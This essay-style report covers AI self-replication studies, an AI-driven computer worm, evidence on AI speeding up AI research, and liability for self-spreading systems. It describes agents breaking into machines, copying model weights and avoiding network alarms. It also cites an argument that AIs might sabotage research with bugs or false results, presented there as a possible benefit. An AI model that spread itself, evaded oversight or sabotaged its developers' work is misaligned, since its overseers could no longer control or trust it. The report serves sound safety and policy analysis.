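| Model doing the work | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
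| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |

Claude and GPT could not copy themselves, because their weights stay with Anthropic and OpenAI, so both installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude's 81% therefore measures how well it breaks into a machine and installs another company's model. Among models that copied their own weights, Qwen3.6-27B did best, at 33%. This fairly small model has 27 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU.

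These abilities improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its runs. Opus 4.5 reached 16% that November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% in February 2026. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of the runs it didn't refuse.

The team also tested whether a copy could make the next copy. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Researchers began each later round from a saved copy of an earlier success, so these are rates for single links in a chain. If each link got only one attempt, the chance of completing all three would be

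0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand.

Qwen3.6-27B completed a full chain of copies without anyone restarting it along the way. The researchers gave it one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and copied itself there. That copy broke into a machine in Finland, and the copy it made there broke into one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes for each new copy. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued. One completed chain proves that this is possible, but not that it would happen often.

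The researchers gave the agent considerable help. Every target had one easily exploited weakness and no other defences. Such weaknesses do regularly turn up in real software, as Air and colleagues point out, but a company that owns expensive GPUs will often have more than one layer of protection. The researchers also made the next target's address available on each machine, so the agent never had to search the internet for a target. All three targets had a suitable GPU, which very few computers have.

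On a real network, the size of the transfer might also set off an alarm. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 gigabytes. Sending them over a 100-megabit office connection would take 72 minutes at full speed, and a company that monitors its traffic would have a good chance of noticing. Some of the agents avoided this by downloading the publicly available weights from Hugging Face, which looks much more like a programmer's ordinary work.

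In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Landymore quotes Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote the paper, as saying that we are close to the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the study more as a glimpse of how AI hacking tools are developing. Their reading fits the experiment better, because the agents did what their prompt asked and nobody tried to remove the copies.

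### A worm on a simulated company network

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. Like other worms of its time, it could exploit only the weaknesses its makers had chosen, so fixing those weaknesses stopped it.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype worm without this limit. It uses an open-weight model, small enough to run on one GPU, to work out a separate attack for each machine. When the worm captures a computer with a GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. On weaker devices it installs only a small program that sends queries to the model on a captured GPU machine. These small programs are not complete replicas of the AI system, but they let the worm spread to devices that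 cannot run the model.

The team ran the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time, without human intervention. On average, it gained extensive control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. A company might have only days to install a fix before such a worm could use a notice to attack it.

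The researchers gave every machine at least one known weakness, so the 61.8% is not an estimate for a real company. They also built the worm to spread and gave the model software that supplied the technical facts it lacked. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated small models because these models can often choose a sensible attack but don't know the details needed to carry it out. A criminal group could build similar software, though perhaps not quickly.

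The experiment understates the danger in one respect, because the team deliberately left out any attempt by the worm to hide. Hiding would matter on a real network, where security staff would be looking for the worm. The simulated network had no such staff, so the experiment barely tested whether the worm could survive attempts to remove it.

The paper was still under peer review when it appeared. The team responsibly withheld many details that could help criminals, but this means other researchers need its permission to check the result properly.

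### Small models on household devices

Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm both depended on GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether an AI could replicate without them. Their post, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, combines several experiments, each covering part of the replication process.

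One of them tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model at all. The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, was too large for any one box, so they divided it among all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. A page of about 650 tokens would take

650 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1,670 seconds

or 28 minutes. According to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), people set up this arrangement by hand.

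Another experiment tested whether a small model could install an AI system on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, got a second small model running on eight of nine types of device. volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that when each generation left notes about what had worked and what had failed, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones.

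The most complete test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

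Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, gives GLM-5.2's size as 744 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 372 gigabytes, the entire memory of 93 TV boxes. GLM-5.2 could complete the task but was far too big for these devices, and the models that could fit on them failed to complete it. Like Claude in Palisade's test, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the eight machines, according to 华尔街见闻.

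Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected to the study on other grounds. He complained that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The researchers had used their own software to start the AI programs and had instructed them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer is right about the design, and Zhou and Freeman themselves treat the results as an upper bound for this reason, as Saxton (2026) points out in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

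The missing password is more realistic than it looks. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, infected around two million machines, many of them cheap TV boxes. Some of the boxes left the factory with the same maintenance connection open, according to volny.centrum.cz. Branded Android devices usually keep it closed and require the owner's approval before anyone can connect. The test is therefore reasonably representative of the least secure boxes on the market, but not of most household electronics.

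The researchers left out the break-in because earlier studies had covered it, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). Their test therefore doesn't show how often an agent can break in and then install a model. An agent that succeeds at each step 50% of the time may do both less than 25% of the time, because a break-in can use up the memory or attention it needs for the installation. In Palisade's test, most of the runs in which Qwen3.5-122B broke in failed afterwards. It gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs without a refusal, but the second agent it started found the model's files in only 26%.

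### The forecast for the end of the year

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. They think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of them could be ready in 6 to 12 months, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*.

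A model that can do each step of self-replication but not the whole sequence may be closer to success than it seems, because a small improvement in reliability at each step can more than double the success rate. Suppose the process has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish in about 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish in about 82%.

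Still, very small models make odd mistakes. Adrian Saxton, who writes about AI security, put one with a billion parameters on the cheap computer that runs his lights at home. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. His experience doesn't refute the forecast, because the models in Anthropic's tests are at least nine times as large, but they would also have to do much more than he asked of his.

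Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because it sells access to closed models and competes with companies that give theirs away. The measurements still deserve consideration, and anyone could repeat some of them with a few hundred dollars' worth of TV boxes. But Anthropic's interest is a reason to want somebody else to repeat them before a government restricts open-weight models based on the forecast.

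### Which objections small models weaken

File size matters much less with a small model. This table assumes a 100-megabit connection at full speed. The sizes are estimates based on parameter counts, except the last, which is the size of the file Saxton used.

| Model | Bytes for each parameter | Size of the weights | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | 1 | 744 GB | 16.5 hours |
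| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 54 GB | 72 minutes |
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 0.5 | 4 GB | 5 minutes |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | Compressed | 0.77 GB | 1 minute |

Sending four gigabytes is about as conspicuous as downloading a film, so few households would notice it. Scarce hardware is also less of an obstacle, since there are millions of poorly protected TV boxes and comparatively few GPUs. But replication is slower. Preparing a device took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours, according to volny.centrum.cz, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double.

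A population of this kind would also have little computing power. If a replicator took over as many devices as Kimwolf did and needed 15 for each copy of the model, it could run about 133,000 copies. Together, the copies would have roughly the computing power of 40 data-centre GPUs, which is tiny by the standards of companies that train AI. The population could still do the kinds of harm botnets already do, such as flooding websites with traffic or trying stolen passwords.

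The objection that researchers told the models to spread is a strong reply to anyone who takes these tests as evidence that an AI will escape by its own choice. It does little to address the fear that a criminal will release a worm on purpose, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can give it the same instruction. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of Palisade's requests, and OpenAI could also have closed the account of a customer who kept asking. But a criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to close and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

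Planted weaknesses in the test computers are still a good reason to doubt the results, even when the model is small. A smaller file doesn't make a well-protected computer easier to enter, and smaller models are generally worse at finding a way in. The Toronto worm is the best evidence against this objection, but it attacked machines that the team had made vulnerable on purpose. Only a test against ordinary, properly maintained computers would settle how much the planted weaknesses matter, and nobody could responsibly run one on the open internet.

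### Survival outside a test

Nobody has publicly documented a population of AI copies sustaining itself outside a test. Saxton quotes the Anthropic researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". In the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and Claude Mythos 5's harmful package ran on 15 systems, but the companies' accounts do not describe either model installing its own weights on a victim's machine.

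The absence of a known case is only moderately reassuring. A population of AI copies could have stayed hidden, although it would have to use electricity and network connections that somebody pays for. Open-weight models that can complete every step of self-replication in a test have also existed only since early 2026, so there has been little time for a case to occur.

Older botnets give some idea of how removal might go. *Anthropic предупреждает* uses the example of Mirai, which took over cameras and routers in 2016 by trying default passwords. Internet providers that cut off infected customers removed 92% of infections in 14 days. The same success against two million devices would leave 160,000, enough for more than 10,000 copies of a model that needs 15 devices per copy, if the survivors could regroup. The first devices removed would probably be the easiest to find. Zhou and Freeman expect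 an AI botnet to adapt to defences on its own, which Mirai could not do, but no published test has pitted a replicator against people trying to remove it.

Household devices may also be the wrong place to look for self-replicating AI. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* includes two other possibilities mentioned by the researchers: a model skilled enough to break into data centres quickly, and one that cheats people out of money to pay for computing. Either could be much larger than a model that fits on a TV box. A stolen or rented GPU is also easier to trace than a household device, because its owner watches the bill.

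An agent inside an AI company starts with more of what it needs to replicate, because the weights and GPUs are already there. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a 2026 METR report concluded that such agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start small deployments that the company had not approved, though they were still weak at parts of the task. As he describes it, the motive comes from training rather than a wish to survive. Developers reward their models for solving hard problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power often helps.

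## How fast AI can improve AI

AI agents inside an AI company help build its next model by writing code, running experiments and checking the results. If the next model does this work better, the one after it may arrive sooner. Principle 22 of the Asilomar list applies to this improvement only if it could be rapid.

### From Good's prediction to the present

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than they could, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". His argument gives a reason to expect successive improvements, but no estimate of how long each would take. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive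 reinvestment, meaning how much more capable a system becomes when it applies its existing abilities to improving itself.

The loop of AI improving AI can start well before AI surpasses people at everything. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots. Its agents now write and run code and pass hours of work to other agents. People still choose the problems, but the loop would close completely if agents could design and train a successor without them.

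People disagree about whether "recursive self-improvement" has already begun, partly because they define it differently. Some use the term whenever a model's abilities contribute to the next model, as METR (2026) notes, while others reserve it for development without humans or for growth faster than exponential. A law that applied to "recursive self-improvement" would already cover every large AI developer under the broad definition and probably none under the narrower ones.

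### A model of the feedback

A simple equation describes how the loop might behave:

dS/dt = k·S^r

S is the AI's capability, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly progress feeds back into further progress. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so capability doubles at regular intervals. For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. This table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

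| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 87 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 31 months |

With r at 0.5, progress never stops, but it takes longer and longer. With r at 1.5, the intervals shrink so quickly that even an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 41 months:

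12 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41

Nothing real becomes infinitely capable, so before then something would run out and r would fall.

In the equation, the number of researchers and computers stays fixed. In practice, AI companies add more of both every year, so their models can improve at a steady or rising pace even when r is well below 1. We therefore can't infer r from a steep line on a chart of AI progress.

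*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks r down into measurable parts. It tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given capability. Efficiency affects the pace of further discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the research.

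Suppose that 1% more efficiency directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.4%. It also makes the AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.8% to the pace of discovery. Then

r = 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8

and progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people or computers. If the AI became a better researcher, so that each 1% of capability added 1.4%, r would be 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues call growth of this kind a "self-sustaining acceleration". It could still be temporary, because r can change as the work goes on.

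### What holds the loop back

Problems usually get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a small example from AI research. Contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder. When METR gave the task to six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 each, they made only small contributions. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

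Slow experiments limit how much faster coding can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five spent writing code and five spent waiting for test models to train. An AI that writes the code ten times faster cuts the project to 5.5 weeks, making it only about 1.8 times as fast. Even an AI that wrote the code instantly would only double the speed. Anthropic has already run into a similar limit, because its agents produce more code than its staff can easily review.

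Computing power is limited too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A better AI researcher may think of more experiments, but each one still needs chips. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents at once solves many problems faster but helps much less on harder ones, where the gains may stop altogether.

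Some of these limits could ease because a more capable model earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this additional feedback loop in their theory but leave it out of their main estimate because they expect it to be slower.

### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and the company considers it conservative because automatic tools also wrote some of the remaining lines. It doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

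Choosing the next step in an investigation is closer to research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. On another 127 moments, in which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time. The models seem useful as a second opinion when a researcher is about to make a mistake, but an assistant that also overruled good decisions would do a lot of damage.

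In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and the index depends partly on Claude's own ratings of who led it. The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own assessment, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

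Neither company's figure measures how much faster its models are improving. An AI could lead a quarter of the research and save little time if it led the easiest quarter. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

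### An outside estimate of the pace

METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and published the results on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many tests into one score. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup is 1.5 to 2.8.

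This is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic reported in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, because METR included newer models that the company had not released. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later pace look faster.

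Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

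The loop sustains itself only if each improvement in the AI speeds up research enough to keep the acceleration going without extra people or chips. If a company gives every researcher a useful tool, research may become twice as fast and then stay at that speed, so a doubled pace doesn't mean that r is above 1.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In a rough calculation from public data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling research effort triples algorithmic efficiency, because each has tripled about once a year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch index. The acceleration continues only if those 7 points roughly triple research effort, which means each point has to raise effective research by about 15%.

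To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. There was no clear evidence in early 2025 that AI made engineers faster. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. The paper therefore concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because faster staff do not speed up the parts of research that depend on chips.

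The figure is also an average over more than a year, so it could hide a recent rise. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% per point, productivity doubles in about five points (1.15⁵ ≈ 2), so these estimates would put the loop above the threshold if the internal model was less than five points ahead of Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought, and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. But a better measurement of these productivity gains could change the paper's conclusion.

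The futurist Ramez Naam estimated in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures in the Cunningham paper imply a much smaller gap, a factor of about 1.7 (15 ÷ 9). Estimates this far apart suggest that nobody knows r well enough to rely on a single figure.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has since weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic. His argument about real work has held up better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures for the length of internal tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts had predicted.

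Naam and METR could both be right. They studied different companies, and AI may be improving quickly at tasks with a clear score but more slowly at ordinary research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most jobs require. A fast feedback loop in the narrow abilities would still matter for safety, because hacking also has results that are easy to check.

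### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

Good assumed that a machine able to build a better one would do so. Two academics have argued that it might refuse, because the better machine could turn against it.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses an economic model of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, in a world where the strong can take everything from the weak. This AI could build a second AI that specialises in gaining power. But the second AI would be stronger than the first and would seek resources for its own purposes, so the first could end up with no paperclips. The first AI therefore does better by never switching the second one on.

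The result depends on the assumption that an AI can improve only by building separate, specialised AIs. Gans accepts that the danger returns if one AI can grow more powerful while keeping its original goal. Even in his model, the paperclip maker would switch on an AI that specialises in research, because that AI would not gain power directly and the paperclip maker could withhold resources from it. AI companies are now trying to build this kind of research AI.

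*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) avoids some of these assumptions. It starts from the familiar worry that training can give an AI a different goal from the one its makers intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, which were always scarce in training. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it had no use for.

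Salib argues that an AI training its own successor would face the same problem. Suppose training an AI to produce paperclips has led it to value bending metal rather than making paperclips. It trains a better system with the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting is more efficient. The successor makes more paperclips, but it uses metal that the first AI wanted to bend. Rewriting its own code would not solve the problem, because the rewritten AI might no longer care about bending.

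Whether an AI would stop for this reason depends on which abilities it gains first. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is easier than improving an AI, and that improving an AI is easier than controlling the goals of the result. Many people can follow the argument for AI risk, but few can build a better model, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee its goals. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore see the danger before it could remove it, so he predicts that progress would level off at about that point if the decision were left to AIs.

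Salib's argument is fairly persuasive about an AI that has lasting goals of its own and decides for itself whether to build a successor. But today, companies make that decision. When an Anthropic engineer tells Claude to make a training program faster, Claude can help build the next model without deciding that it should exist. Salib concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, and could do it with narrow systems that have no awareness of their own goals. His argument gives no reason to expect that companies will stop improving AI.

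Salib suggests that AIs that feared their successors might sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. He presents this as a possible benefit, since it could prevent people from building something worse. If he is right, it may also create a new problem for developers, because the system writing most of their code would have a reason to make some of it faulty.

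### Who has examined the work

As AI does more of the development, fewer people know how each part of the system works. Suppose an engineer spends two hours a day reviewing code. In 2024 she had 100 lines to check each day, or 72 seconds per line. With eight times as much code, she has nine seconds per line. She is in a similar position to the clerk who approved the false invoice, but she is approving parts of a system that may run on thousands of customers' computers.

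Anthropic has added an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed code change. The company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. A reviewer based on the same model that wrote the code may miss that model's mistakes. Anthropic warns that rare faults in today's models could grow as those models build their successors, while people understand them less and less.

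Suppose the dentist's lawyer asks why the agent deleted files on a stranger's server when it ran out of space. The cause may be a training exercise that rewarded agents for freeing up disk space. An employee who designed the exercise can explain what she intended and which tests she ran. If instead one AI agent designed it, another approved it and an engineer glanced at the summary, the developer can produce the records, but it may have no employee who can explain the choice.

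The developer should still have to pay. It decided to use code that nobody had read carefully, and it could expect some of it to be faulty. The engineer has a much better excuse, because her employer chose how much she had to approve. A company that wants her to answer for the code has to give her enough time to understand it, even if that delays the next model.

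## Why blame after the fact is not enough for self-spreading systems

A court can order the travel agency to pay for the dentist's X-rays because the agency has an address and some money, and its agent stopped when the job was done. A system that copies itself from machine to machine may have no owner that anyone can find, and it may still be spreading when the case comes to court. The argument for controlling such systems in advance has four premises:

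1. Liability protects people by compensating victims and by giving firms a reason to be careful.
2. It does both fully only if the victim can identify a defendant who is able to pay, and if somebody can stop and repair the harm.
3. A system that spreads itself, or rapidly improves itself, may cause harm that doesn't meet these conditions.
4. Safeguards put in place beforehand would prevent enough of this harm to be worth their cost.

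If all four are true, safeguards should come first for such systems. The fourth is needed because the failure of one remedy doesn't prove that another works.

### What liability is for

The first premise is fairly safe, but deterrence matters more than compensation. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more, on average, for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, getting $90,000 to the dentist would cost at least another $90,000 in legal fees and time. Insurance can pay victims much more cheaply, so Shavell concludes in *Liability for accidents* (2008) that liability must be justified largely by making people more careful.

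The premise leaves out that a lawsuit can force the agency to produce its logs, but this benefit also comes only after the harm.

### Four factors for choosing between liability and regulation

A government can make firms pay for the harm they cause, or it can tell them beforehand which precautions to take. Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the better choice depends on four factors: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each method costs to administer.

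All four favour liability in the dentist's case. The travel agency knows better than any official what its agent can reach. It can probably pay the $90,000, and the dentist has good reason to sue if the records lead to the agency. Courts would act only after somebody suffers harm, while inspectors would have to visit thousands of firms whose agents never break into anything.

Two of the factors still mostly favour liability when a system can copy itself. The developer usually knows more about the system than a regulator does, and inspections cost money even in years when nothing escapes. The case for prior control therefore depends on how likely it is that the responsible firm couldn't pay or would never face a lawsuit.

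Regulators sometimes know more than firms, and Shavell (1983) adds this possibility to his basic model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In 2026, models from several developers attacked the same real website during tests run by one contractor. Each developer could see only its own part, but a regulator that received every developer's incident reports might have noticed the pattern.

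### A firm that cannot pay

A person with $30,000 has little reason to care whether he causes $30,000 of damage or $100,000, since he loses everything either way. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses this example to show why liability gives people and firms too little incentive to avoid harm when they could cause more than they can pay for. He also gives the example of an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

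The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is

0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

but the firm can lose only what it has:

0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

A $2 billion precaution would remove the risk and leave society $8 billion better off on average. But it would save the firm only $0.5 billion in expected losses, so the firm won't buy it if it cares only about money.

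In Shavell's 1983 model, a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, and q is the chance that victims sue. The last term is the smaller of the harm h and the firm's assets y. In the example above, q is 1. If victims sued only half the time, the firm's expected loss would fall to $0.25 billion.

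The firm would still buy a precaution that removed the risk for less than $0.5 billion, so liability loses its effect gradually. A firm worth more than $200 billion would buy the $2 billion precaution too. Some technology companies are worth more than that, but much of their value comes from expected future profits, which would shrink after a disaster they caused.

Shavell also finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $0.3 billion and halves the chance of disaster to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the firm would pay $0.3 billion and still face an expected loss of $0.25 billion, for a total of $0.55 billion, which is more than the $0.5 billion it faces by doing nothing. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution the law expects owes nothing if an accident still happens, so the precaution costs the firm only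 $0.3 billion in total and the firm takes it.

This somewhat weakens the case for strict liability when the possible harm is very large. But under negligence, the careful firm pays nothing towards the remaining risk, which still costs society an average of $5 billion per release, so the firm may release too many such agents.

### A defendant nobody can find

Firms that expect to escape detection also have too little reason to be careful. Shavell's remedy is to multiply the damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that victims successfully sue. If they succeed for only one harm in four, a court would order the firm to pay four times the loss, or $360,000 for the dentist's $90,000. The firm would then pay an average of $90,000 per harm, which matches the loss. If victims succeed only once in 1,000 cases, the award would have to be $90 million, which would probably bankrupt the travel agency. The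 remedy fails entirely if nobody can ever trace the harm, because no court would order the firm to pay anything.

If a copy of a self-spreading system runs on a hijacked machine using its own weights, the developer has no records for tracing it. If the system uses an open-weight model, identifying the model won't reveal who launched the system.

Self-spreading systems could still be traceable. The first copy has to run somewhere, perhaps in a company's test or on a rented server billed to a named customer. An accidental escape from a well-run laboratory would probably leave a trail, but a criminal who released a worm on purpose would try to avoid leaving one.

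### A harm that keeps growing

Suppose each copy of a system makes new copies at an average rate of b per day, while defenders remove each copy at an average rate of d per day. If there is one copy at the start, the expected number after t days is

e^((b−d)t)

where e is about 2.718. The table uses invented rates, with b at 0.5 throughout.

| | d = 0.2 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of a copy | 5 days | 40 hours |
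| Expected number of copies | Doubles every 2.3 days | Halves every 6.9 days |
| Expected copies after 30 days | About 8,100 | 0.05 |
| Chance that all copies eventually disappear | 40% | 100% |

With d at 0.2, the population grows by a factor of e^0.3 a day, which gives e⁹ ≈ 8,100 after 30 days. It could still die out early if defenders happened to remove the first copy before it made another. Call the chance of eventual extinction p. The first event is removal with probability 0.2/0.7 and copying with probability 0.5/0.7. After copying there are two copies, and the descendants of both have to die out, which has probability p². So

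p = (0.2 + 0.5p²) ÷ 0.7

The smaller solution is 0.4, or in general d/b when b is greater than d. The average of 8,100 therefore includes many cases in which nothing survives. When the population survives, it averages about 13,500 copies after 30 days. If ten copies start separately, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500.

Early action matters a great deal in this model. The expected number of copies is about 1,000 on day 23 and about eight times that a week later. If defenders notice on day 30 and raise the removal rate from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected number starts to fall but takes another 90 days to reach one. Three quarters of the copies' total running time comes after day 30.

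No damages claim would be finished by then. In the Florida Autopilot case, more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict. A judge can act much sooner by ordering somebody to stop a harmful activity, but the order achieves little if nobody controls the copies. Some harm also remains after the copies are gone. If a copy publishes patients' medical records, deleting it does not make the records private again.

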